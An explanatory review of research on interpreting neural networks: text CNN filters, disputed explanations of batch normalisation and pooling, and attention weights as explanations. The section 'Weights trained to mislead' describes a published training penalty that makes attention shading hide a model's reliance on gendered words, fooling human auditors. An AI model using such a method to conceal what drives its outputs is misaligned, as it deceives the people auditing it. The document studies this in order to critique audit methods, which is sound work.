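Across the network's filters, the highest-scoring phrases in real text scored about 30% lower on average than the highest-scoring word combinations possible. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that some words have high scores because these scores never matter. If a word rarely appears beside other high-scoring words, its n-grams are rarely the filter's highest-scoring ones in a text, and its score in that slot is more or less random. They add that someone might fool a classifier by inserting high-scoring nonsense phrases, but they did not test this.

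Real text contains only a small fraction of the possible word combinations, so even a filter with a single family would probably fall short of its maximum. The gap therefore does not refute the one-family claim. Jacovi and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. One was that a filter might respond to several families of n-grams that rely on different slots, and the other was that some slots might rule words out.

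To look for several families, they grouped the n-grams above each filter's threshold by their slot scores, using an algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. For one filter in the Yelp network, this produced two groups, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams. The larger group contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", with average slot scores of 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79. The smaller contained "go wrong bringing" and "go wrong pairing", with averages of 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12. "Go wrong" counts as praise here because Yelp reviewers mostly use it in phrases like "can't go wrong". "Go wrong bringing" scored 9.90, almost as much as "was super intriguing" at 10.01, so the smaller group was not just noise near the threshold.

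Calling this filter a praise detector would be a weak defence of the original claim. Both groups are favourable, but the name would also fit most filters that count towards "positive" in a sentiment classifier, and it would not have led anyone to expect "go wrong". Jacovi and colleagues write that a filter often detects several families, but they give no count, so the evidence is weaker on how common such filters are.

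### Filters that suppress phrases

To find out whether slots also rule words out, Jacovi and colleagues took high-scoring n-grams and searched for low-scoring ones that differed by a single word. These are four of the results for one filter in the electronics network:

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.3 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.5 |
| is only useful | 2.3 | −2.82 | 3.96 | 3.44 |
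| is not useful | 2.3 | −3.4 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.3 | 3.24 | −2.8 | 2.74 |

"Useful" adds 3.96 whether or not the reviewer found the product useful. In the middle slot, "not" subtracts 3.4, which brings the total for "is not useful" down to 2.86. If "not" merely failed to match anything, it would score about zero and the total would be 6.26. Jacovi and colleagues single out n-grams whose negative slot scores pull them below the filter's threshold, so that the filter suppresses phrases it would otherwise have detected.

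A list of the filter's top phrases would not show this suppression. Suppression is still compatible with the idea of a phrase detector, since it helps the filter distinguish "extremely useful" from "not useful". But it is cruder than understanding negation. The score is a sum, so "not" in the middle slot subtracts 3.4 whatever the next word is, and "is not useless" gets the same penalty as "is not useful".

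### What remains of the claim

Jacovi and colleagues say that they "refined" the common view, which is fair because their findings narrowed the phrase-detector claim without refuting it. Filters respond to n-grams, and their pooled values feed into the decision, but a filter can respond to more than one family of n-grams, and many of the n-grams that pooling selects are irrelevant to the decision.

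The study has its own limits. Its networks were small, with word vectors of 50 numbers and 10 or 50 filters, whereas Kim used vectors of 300 numbers and 100 filters of each width. With fewer filters, families may have to share them more often. All three datasets also involve the same task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. The threshold method requires a single linear layer between the pooled values and the output, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, could not use it on their own network, which had an extra layer there.

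Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tested the claim by trying to replace the filters of a film-review classifier with lists of their highest-scoring words. For filters one word wide, the rules classified 83.0% of reviews correctly, nearly matching the network's 83.4%. When the network also had filters up to five words wide, it reached 87.8%, but the rules reached only about 82%, whether they required listed words in all of a filter's slots or in any one of them. Libovický concluded that neither reading of the wider filters was entirely correct. A new classifier trained on the same word lists reached 85.9%, so the lists contain most of the useful information, but this does not show that the original network combined the words as the new classifier did.

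People can still learn something about a filter from its phrases. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) showed crowd workers the n-grams that each of 30 filters selected from restaurant reviews, and asked whether the n-grams conveyed positive or negative sentiment. They then ranked the filters by how well the answers matched the class each filter supported in the network. Disabling the ten best-matched filters reduced performance far more than disabling the middle ten, while disabling the worst ten improved it slightly. They retrained the final layer after each change, so the result shows how useful the filters were but not exactly how the original network relied on them.

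The same study went beyond sentiment and found mixed filters in a network that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses. Some filters responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which combine gender with occupation. The crowd workers judged most of these relevant to the job, so those filters stayed on. One annotator then disabled every filter whose main phrases included a gendered word, an average of 12 out of 30. This reduced the network's gender bias further but slightly lowered its F1 score (a measure of accuracy), from 0.950 to 0.933. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite the 2018 finding as a limit on their method, because a filter with one useful pattern and one harmful pattern is hard to switch off.

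In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), Na, Choe and colleagues studied deeper networks that process text character by character. They reported units that respond to related words, such as "legal", "law" and "legislative". To name a unit, they repeated each candidate word or phrase until it filled a sentence, and kept the three that activated the unit most. Units responded more to ordinary sentences containing their three concepts than to random sentences, so the names have some basis. But the method gives every unit exactly three concepts, so it cannot show how many families of related words or phrases the unit responds to.

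DNA offers a cleaner test because researchers can plant known patterns in the data. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, inserted 12 known *motifs*, short patterns that certain proteins bind to, into random DNA sequences and trained networks to detect them. 98% of first-layer filters matched a planted motif when the layer pooled over 25 neighbouring positions, but fewer than 1% did when it pooled over two. Even so, the networks were about equally accurate (0.973 and 0.966, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

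Koo and Eddy argue that narrow pooling preserves the positions of fragments, so later layers can assemble them into whole motifs. The first filters then need to learn only the fragments. Wide pooling blurs the positions, so the first filters must learn whole motifs. Kim's network pools over the whole text and has no later filters, so the same reasoning suggests that its filters are unusually easy to name. Koo and Eddy also found that 24% of the filters in the network with narrow pooling matched some motif in a standard database, but hardly any matched a motif in the data. A plausible match is therefore weak evidence of what a filter detects when there are many possible names to choose from.

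The view that each filter detects one family of phrases persisted after the 2018 study. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) says that filters tend to detect a specific type of meaning, citing one that selected "horrible" in one review and "worse" in another. It also reports that different filters selected overlapping phrases, such as "will not" and "will not connect", so several filters can detect the same family. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) applies the idea more cautiously. It uses filters to find phrases that may influence readers, and leaves researchers to test whether they do.

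## Batch normalisation and pooling, 2015–2026

Training determines what a neuron or filter responds to, but engineers choose to add batch normalisation and pooling. Both were taught with an explanation of why they help. A researcher can check whether such a part is useful by training the network without it, but this doesn't establish why it is useful. The part can help even if the usual explanation is wrong.

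### The reason given for batch normalisation

During training, a network processes its examples in small groups called batches, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each one. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling each neuron's values across the batch, just before the ReLU or similar function:

normalised value = (value − batch average) ÷ batch standard deviation

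output = γ × normalised value + β

The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread, and γ and β are two numbers that the network learns. Suppose a neuron has values of 2, 2, 6 and 6 on a batch of four examples. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If γ is 3 and β is 10, the outputs are 7, 7, 13 and 13. Training can also restore the original values by setting γ to 2 and β to 4.

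Ioffe and Szegedy's image classifier needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy without batch normalisation and 13.3 million with it. When they also raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fivefold and made several smaller changes, it needed 2.1 million. The original network broke down at that learning rate. The *Batch Normalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* credits the method, together with a design called residual blocks, with making it routine to train networks of over 100 layers.

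Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in *internal covariate shift*, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its weights during training. When training adjusts the earlier layers, the later ones receive different inputs and have to adapt again. If normalisation kept those inputs steady, the later layers could learn faster.

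Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence came from a small network that read handwritten digits. They trained it with and without batch normalisation and tracked the inputs to one typical neuron in the last hidden layer. These inputs drifted during training in the ordinary version but stayed much steadier in the normalised one, which also learned faster. But the results would have looked the same if normalisation had steadied the inputs and sped up training for some unrelated reason.

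### A speculation repeated as fact

About a year later, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) described internal covariate shift as an important problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had "identified", and offered another way to remove it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt used internal covariate shift as their first example of speculation that readers take for explanation. They quoted a later paper that called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

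Lipton and Steinhardt mainly object that the original claim was too vague to be true or false. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that normalisation reduces changes in the distribution of activations, but never specified how to measure those changes. Their name for them, *internal covariate shift*, also gained authority from its resemblance to an established term. In statistics, *covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs of cats has to work at night. Inside a network, an update to the earlier layers can change both a later layer's inputs and their relation to the labels.

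Lipton and Steinhardt don't object to speculation that is clearly labelled. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section labelled "Motivation". They also give examples of the same fault from Steinhardt's own papers.

### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues had tested the claim two months earlier in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of VGG, a standard image classifier, on small colour photographs: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with both batch normalisation and random noise added after each normalisation. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting.

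The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one, and both trained much better than the plain network, even though the noisy network's inputs were less stable than the plain network's. If batch normalisation worked by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have removed most of its benefit.

Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all. So unstable inputs can do harm, and batch normalisation may help a network tolerate them. This differs from the original claim that normalisation helps by making the inputs stable.

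Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the idea of a layer having to adapt. The *gradient* is the list of numbers that training uses to decide how to adjust each weight. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after an update to all the earlier layers:

shift = size of (gradient before the update − gradient after it)

By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had at least as much shift as those without it. The difference was greatest in a 25-layer network without ReLUs. Without batch normalisation, this network had almost no shift. With it, the two gradients were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

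They also tested replacing the standard deviation with other measures of the size of the activations. These variants made the inputs less stable than in a network with no normalisation, but improved training about as much as batch normalisation did.

Together these results refute the claim that batch normalisation works by stabilising each layer's inputs, at least for the networks tested. The detailed experiments covered only two designs, though Santurkar and colleagues report similar preliminary results on others.

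### The smoother surface and its critics

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation lets training take longer steps by making the *loss* surface smoother. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The surface can be pictured as a landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. The gradient gives the slope at the current location, and each training step goes downhill. On a rough surface, the slope may be quite different a short distance away, so long steps are risky.

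They tested this by moving different distances along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changed. Early in training, it changed almost a hundred times less in the normalised network. They also proved similar results for a single added normalisation layer.

A year later, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, measured the curvature of the surface, meaning how quickly the slope changes, across the whole network. They removed batch normalisation from ResNets, image classifiers of varying depth:

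| Layers | Accuracy with batch normalisation | Accuracy without | Surface without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.01% | 87.27% | Flatter |
| 32 | 92.05% | 66.57% | More curved |
| 38 | 92.37% | 53.65% | More curved |
| 56 | 93.59% | Training failed | – |

The deeper networks fit the smoothness account, but the 20-layer network does not, because batch normalisation improved its accuracy while making the surface more curved. The learning rate also affects the final curvature, and Yao and colleagues picked the best rate for each network, so batch normalisation may not account for all of the difference in curvature.

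*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) raises a more basic objection, which depends on that effect. Take a loss with a single weight w and a curvature of s:

loss = ½ × s × w²

The slope at w is s × w. A step with learning rate r therefore moves the weight to

w − r × s × w = (1 − r × s) × w

Each step brings w closer to the bottom, at zero, only if the learning rate r times the curvature s is less than 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature must therefore be below 20. With a curvature of 10, one step takes w straight to the bottom. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so it overshoots further every time.

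In the 2021 experiments on real networks, curvature tended to rise during training until it reached this limit and then stayed near it. This happened with and without batch normalisation, so at a given learning rate both kinds of network ended up at about the same curvature. Santurkar and colleagues' own measurements for VGG fit this pattern. At a learning rate of 0.1, their measure of smoothness was about 20 for both networks, although it fluctuated less in the normalised one.

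Santurkar and colleagues had found a large difference in smoothness for the network without ReLUs, but they had measured it over a distance 30 times longer than an actual training step. The difference disappeared over the length of an actual step.

The normalised network in the 2021 experiments still trained faster at every learning rate tested, so a smoother path cannot explain that advantage. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* does allow that smoothness over longer distances may explain why normalised networks tolerate higher learning rates. Its direct comparisons used only a small image classifier and the network without ReLUs. Each training step in them used all the training data, whereas ordinary training uses one batch at a time.

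Santurkar and colleagues also wrote in 2018 that smoothing explains why batch normalisation prevents exploding gradients, which grow uncontrollably from layer to layer. But *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) reports that in deep networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers), batch normalisation itself makes gradients explode at the start of training.

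*Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) disproved a lemma in the 2018 paper, which stated that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point. In the counterexample, a single neuron starts with weights that are optimal without batch normalisation. The lemma implies that these weights are also optimal with it, but they are not, because the gradient there is not zero. This result shows only that the claimed advantage is not guaranteed, which is a weaker conclusion than the title suggests, and it does not affect the separate proofs about smoothness.

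The smoothness account still has support. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalisation can make the steepest parts of the surface far less steep, by a factor that may grow exponentially with the number of normalisation layers. However, this result concerns worst cases, which training may never come near.

Smoothness is still disputed as an explanation, and there are rival accounts. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same positive number does not change its normalised value, so training can adjust the direction of the weights separately from the size of the output. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that this separation explains at least part of the speed-up. *The Affine Divergence* (2025) derives normalisation from the way a change in the weights alters the activations, without appealing to covariate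 shift. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) calls a full theory of the stabilising effect an open question.

Some teaching texts still give the 2015 explanation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without batch normalisation the later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", as does *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) in its own account. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) applies this explanation to layer normalisation too, a variant common in transformers that averages over the neurons in a layer instead of over a batch. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues, but only for "additional benefits" of the method. But *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes in a footnote that the reason is "still debated".

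### Pooling and small deformations

Pooling has a much older explanation. A pooling layer in an image network divides each filter's outputs into small blocks, often two by two, and reduces each block to one number, either its largest value or its average. Kim's text classifier pools once, over the whole text, but image networks traditionally pooled several times, between other layers.

Pooling is usually said to make a network tolerate small shifts and distortions in the picture. Suppose a filter's outputs along one row are 0, 9, 0, 0, and the pooling layer keeps the larger number in each pair, giving 9, 0. If the picture moves one place to the left, the outputs become 9, 0, 0, 0 and the result is still 9, 0. If it moves one place to the right, the 9 crosses into the second pair and the result becomes 0, 9. One pooling layer therefore absorbs some small shifts but not others.

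Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, trace the idea that pooling helps networks tolerate shifts and distortions back to research on the visual cortex of cats, where some cells respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact position. LeCun and colleagues gave this tolerance as a reason for pooling in a 1990 paper on reading handwritten digits. By 2018, however, many leading image networks had dropped the pooling layers between their other layers and were at least as accurate.

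To find out what pooling contributed, Ruderman and colleagues warped photographs by moving points on a grid in random directions, by up to 10 pixels each way, and smoothly stretching the picture between them. A person would probably still give the warped picture the same label. For each layer of a network, they then calculated

sensitivity = difference in activations between original and warped picture ÷ typical difference between two unrelated pictures

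A score of 0 means warping the picture did not change the layer's activations, and a score of 1 means it changed them as much as switching to another picture would.

Before training, networks with pooling were less sensitive to warping than networks without it, as the usual explanation predicts. After training, the two kinds had very similar sensitivity at every layer. The networks with pooling had become more sensitive during training, so pooling had made them too tolerant of warping for the task. On a second set of smaller pictures, Ruderman and colleagues compared five ways of shrinking a layer's output, including keeping only the top-left number of each block, and again found little difference after training.

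The study narrows the traditional claim about pooling. Pooling makes an untrained network more tolerant of deformations, but a trained network doesn't need it for that. All the networks in the study still shrank their layers' outputs in some way, so the experiments don't show that a network could do without shrinking them.

Ruderman and colleagues suggest that much of the tolerance to warping comes from smooth filters, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. Such a filter blurs the picture slightly, much as average pooling does. Smoothing the random filters of untrained networks made the networks less sensitive to warping. Training also made filters smoother, especially on artificial tasks in which pictures of the same class were more heavily warped. The evidence is weaker for trained networks, because the researchers did not alter a trained network's filters to see whether its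 tolerance changed.

The choice between pooling and its alternatives did matter when the pictures were labelled at random. Networks with different ways of shrinking their outputs then developed very different patterns of sensitivity, so the similarity seems to depend on having a real task to learn. The study also measured only average sensitivity to random warping, and a network that performs well on average may still fail on a distortion chosen to fool it.

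## Attention weights as explanations, 2014–2026

Attention is another part that engineers build into a network, and it seems to explain the network's answers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced it in 2014 for machine translation, so that a network could draw more heavily on some words of the original than on others as it produced each word of the translation. Attention gives every input word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers soon began to shade words by weight and to present the shading as the reason for a model's answer.

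### From scores to a weighted sum

Before attention comes in, an earlier part of the network, the *encoder*, turns each position in the text into a vector. Attention gives each position a score, which depends on its vector and on what the network learned in training. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of position i = exp(score i) ÷ (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + …)

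Here exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. It is always positive, so no weight is negative, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Finally, attention multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

output = weight 1 × vector 1 + weight 2 × vector 2 + …

For example, the words in the review "a dull film" might have scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If each word's vector is a single number, −3 for "dull" and 0 for the other two words, the output is 0.67 × (−3), or about −2. The rest of the network classifies a review with a negative output as bad.

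If a program shaded the words by weight, "dull" would be the darkest, and in this example the shading would be a fair explanation of the decision. Attention weights look like measures of importance because each word has one and they add up to a fixed total. The model also uses them in its own calculation, whereas most other measures of importance are estimates that a researcher makes afterwards.

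Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a typical claim from a 2016 paper by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They add that one of them had presented attention in the same way. In a 2019 study of gender bias in models that guess people's occupations, De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote that the weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive". (A *token* is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark.)

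### Two tests of the weights

Jain and Wallace tested the idea on several kinds of task. Some models classified film reviews, detected tweets about the side effects of drugs, sorted news articles or identified diagnoses from hospital notes. Others answered questions about a passage or decided whether one sentence followed from another. Most of the models had a *recurrent* encoder (a BiLSTM), which processes the text one word at a time in both directions, so the vector at each position can depend on every word.

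In the first test, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. The other was the change in the output after deleting the word. To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = share of word pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in the opposite order

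A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and the gradient was 0.37 with a recurrent encoder, so the two ranked roughly two in three pairs of words in the same order. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, τ was about 0.65, or roughly five pairs in six. The gap between encoders was larger when the task was to distinguish posts about hockey from posts about baseball, where τ was about 0.1 with the recurrent encoder and 0.65 with the simpler one.

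In the second test, they changed only the attention weights of trained models. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. One film review had a score of 0.01, which meant the model was almost certain the review was negative. The original weights emphasised the word "waste". Adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

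Results were similar for many texts in the other datasets. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes, where changing the weights often changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are enough to identify diabetes, so the model needs to give those words weight.

In their first test, Jain and Wallace did not treat the gradient or the effect of deleting a word as the true measure of its importance. They acknowledged that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking by importance is mostly noise. But this noise should also have reduced the agreement between the gradient and deletion, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

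### Positions and words

The difference between the encoders suggests that attention weights can mislead because each weight applies to the vector at a position, while people take it to apply to the word printed there. In the "a dull film" example, each vector held information about its own word only. A recurrent encoder can spread the effect of "dull" to its neighbours. If all three vectors become −2, the output is −2 whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to 1. The shading could then show 90% of the weight on "a" with no change in the decision.

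Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, put attention weights to an easier test by asking only whether they identified the important vectors, not the important words. They trained networks to sort questions by topic and predict review ratings, then set some attention weights to zero and scaled up the rest so that they again summed to 1.

Some of these networks applied attention to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the network's decision. This may be because several sentences supported the same answer, so removing one made little difference.

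Serrano and Smith removed vectors one after another until the network's decision changed. If the attention weights ranked the vectors well, removing the highest-weighted ones first should change the decision quickly. Ranking the vectors by gradient often changed it after fewer removals. For every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Networks that applied attention to individual words after a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until a large share of the vectors had been removed.

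The results depended on how far the encoder mixed information across words. Decisions changed sooner when each vector could draw only on its close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ranking was generally at least as good as the gradient ranking. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights predict importance, but only noisily.

### The reply

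In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the results of Jain and Wallace's first test convincing but objected to the conclusions from the second. Under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", they argued that attention offers *an* explanation and not *the* explanation, so other weights may produce the same output without making the original explanation false.

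They also objected to how Jain and Wallace had produced the alternative weights. A real model learns its rule for computing attention together with the rest of the network and applies that rule to every text. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without following the rule, so nobody knew whether any trained model would produce such weights.

The first objection depends on what an explanation is supposed to establish. If a shaded review is meant to show that the output depended on giving weight to "waste", then finding that giving the weight to "was" would have produced the same output counts against it. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the objection is fair under a strict definition that requires explanations to be faithful. It has less force if an explanation only needs to be plausible.

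Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the same recurrent networks with all attention weights fixed at equal values, a baseline that Jain and Wallace's earlier work lacked. On IMDB reviews, the F1 score was 0.902 with learned weights and 0.879 with equal ones. On the two news datasets, the difference was less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", since a model that does about as well with equal weights will also tolerate shuffled ones.

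In another test, they asked whether the learned weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They built a simple network that processed each word separately, and imposed weights from different sources on it during training and testing. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Anaemia | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.404 |
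| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.920 | 0.699 |
| Recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.931 | 0.753 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.932 | 0.503 |

The simple network performed better with attention weights from the ordinary recurrent network than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the recurrent network relied on those words in the same way. Its weights were produced after it had processed the whole text, and they might encode part of its prediction.

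The last row comes from complete networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. On three of the four datasets, these weights were of little help to the simple network. But the adversarial network that produced the IMDB weights scored 0.905, matching the original. A recurrent network can evidently judge reviews accurately even when its attention weights are of little use for finding the important words.

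Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist, but the trained networks could not move as far from the original weights as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. They advised caution to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. After this exchange, the original claim holds only in a narrower form. Attention weights often contain information about which words matter, but a high weight does not establish that a word was responsible for the decision.

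### Weights trained to mislead

If a network can make the same predictions with different weights, someone could choose weights that hide what it relies on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easy this is. They picked a set of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the loss during training:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

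The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0 when the forbidden words get no attention, 0.69 when they get half of it, and 4.6 when they get 99%.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the models to use gender. A recurrent network classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly and gave half its attention to gendered words. When trained with a penalty for attending to those words, it was just as accurate but gave them only 0.08% of its attention. A network without access to the gendered words reached 93.3%, so the penalised network must still have been using them.

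Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies shaded by attention weight and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions when the shading used the original weights, and for none when it used the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated shading almost as trustworthy as the original, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4, probably because it still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine". The sample was small, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

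To find out how the information still reached the prediction, Pruthi and colleagues used a task in which the label depended only on the pronouns in a biography. They trained a recurrent network with the penalty and then set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. The same change reduced the accuracy of a network with no encoder to about 50%, no better than guessing. That network could not move information between positions, so training had made the pronouns' vectors much larger to compensate for their tiny weights.

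The method worked less well for smaller networks when the task was to judge a film review with an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence attached. They lost a lot of accuracy once the penalty discouraged attention to the review, though BERT did not. The experiments show that attention can mislead when somebody trains it to, but they do not measure how often ordinary training has that effect. They are still a serious objection to using attention for audits, where the developer may have a reason to hide something.

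### Weight multiplied by size

The enlarged pronoun vectors point to another weakness of shading words by weight. In the example of "a dull film", the word "film" has a weight of 0.24 but adds nothing to the output, because its vector is 0. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring both factors:

contribution of a position = attention weight × length of its vector

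The vector here is the one that attention adds to the sum, after the head has transformed it. Its length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, so the vector (3, 4) has a length of 5. With a weight of 0.5, that vector contributes a length of 2.5, while a vector of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.9 contributes only 0.09.

This helped explain an odd finding about BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, had found that more than half of the attention in BERT's sixth to tenth layers went to a marker that separates passages of text. The marker appeared only twice in a typical 128-token input, so evenly spread attention would have given it 1/64 of the total. Yet changing the attention on it hardly affected BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the marker when it has nothing useful to do, since its weights must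 still add up to 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues supported that idea by measuring the vectors. The marker's vectors were generally small, and smaller where its weights were higher (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was close to zero for ordinary words. Shading the text by weight alone would therefore show a marker that contributes little as the most important part.

They also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. In the best layer, picking the German word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%. Picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%, better than one standard alignment program (28.4%) but worse than another (21.0%). Attention in this model therefore reflects much of the word alignment its inventors had in mind, and taking the size of the vectors into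 account makes that alignment easier to see.

Multiplying attention weights by vector size still doesn't give a full explanation, because two large vectors can cancel each other in the sum, and later layers may not use the result. Attention weights show where information may flow. If a position has a weight of zero in one head, no information passes directly from it through that head, though information about the word there may still arrive through another position. A high weight lets information through, but how much passes depends on the vector, and what the information is about depends on the earlier layers.

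### Attention heads and grammar

A transformer spreads attention over many heads, each with its own set of weights. Clark and colleagues studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. They called attention "naturally interpretable" and looked for heads that specialised in particular grammatical relations.

For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's guess at its grammatical partner. They compared these guesses with a simple rule that always chose the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct guesses:

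| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner (such as "the") and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores somewhat, but it could hardly produce gaps as large as those for direct objects and determiners. Another head was 65% accurate at linking expressions that refer to the same person or thing, close to the 69% of a small rule-based program. Clark and colleagues did not claim that any head handles grammar as a whole, and noted that for many relations the best head barely beat the fixed-distance baseline.

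Other studies gave mixed results. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) describes studies that separately found attention heads favouring words in the object role more than a positional baseline would predict. It also describes one in which the weights were close to uniform and did not point strongly to related words.

These comparisons show that the weights of some heads follow grammatical relations, but not what information those heads pass on or whether BERT's performance depends on it. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large percentage of heads from trained models without much effect on performance. So the presence of a head with a recognisable pattern is weak evidence that the model depends on that head.

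Pruning does not refute the claim that heads have roles. Several heads may do the same job, so any one of them is dispensable. A model can also lose a specific ability with little change in its overall score, as the place classifier did without its bed neuron. To test the direct-object head, a researcher would have to remove it and check whether BERT got worse at sentences that depend on direct objects. Later claims about heads rest on interventions as well as attention patterns. Examples include claims about induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

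All that remains of the grammatical claim is that some heads' weights closely match particular relations. "This head finds direct objects" fairly describes where a head's weights fall, but Clark and colleagues did not test whether it also describes how BERT processes direct objects.

### Attention as explanation since 2020

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the dispute over attention as still open and reports a challenge to the one result that both sides had accepted in 2019. Neely and colleagues argued in 2021 that low agreement with other measures of importance is a poor test, because it assumes that one of those measures is nearly ideal. They found little correlation among a range of such measures. Chaszczewicz also cites Vashishth and colleagues, who objected in 2019 that the critics had concentrated on one type of language task, and who claimed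 that attention explains more in others.

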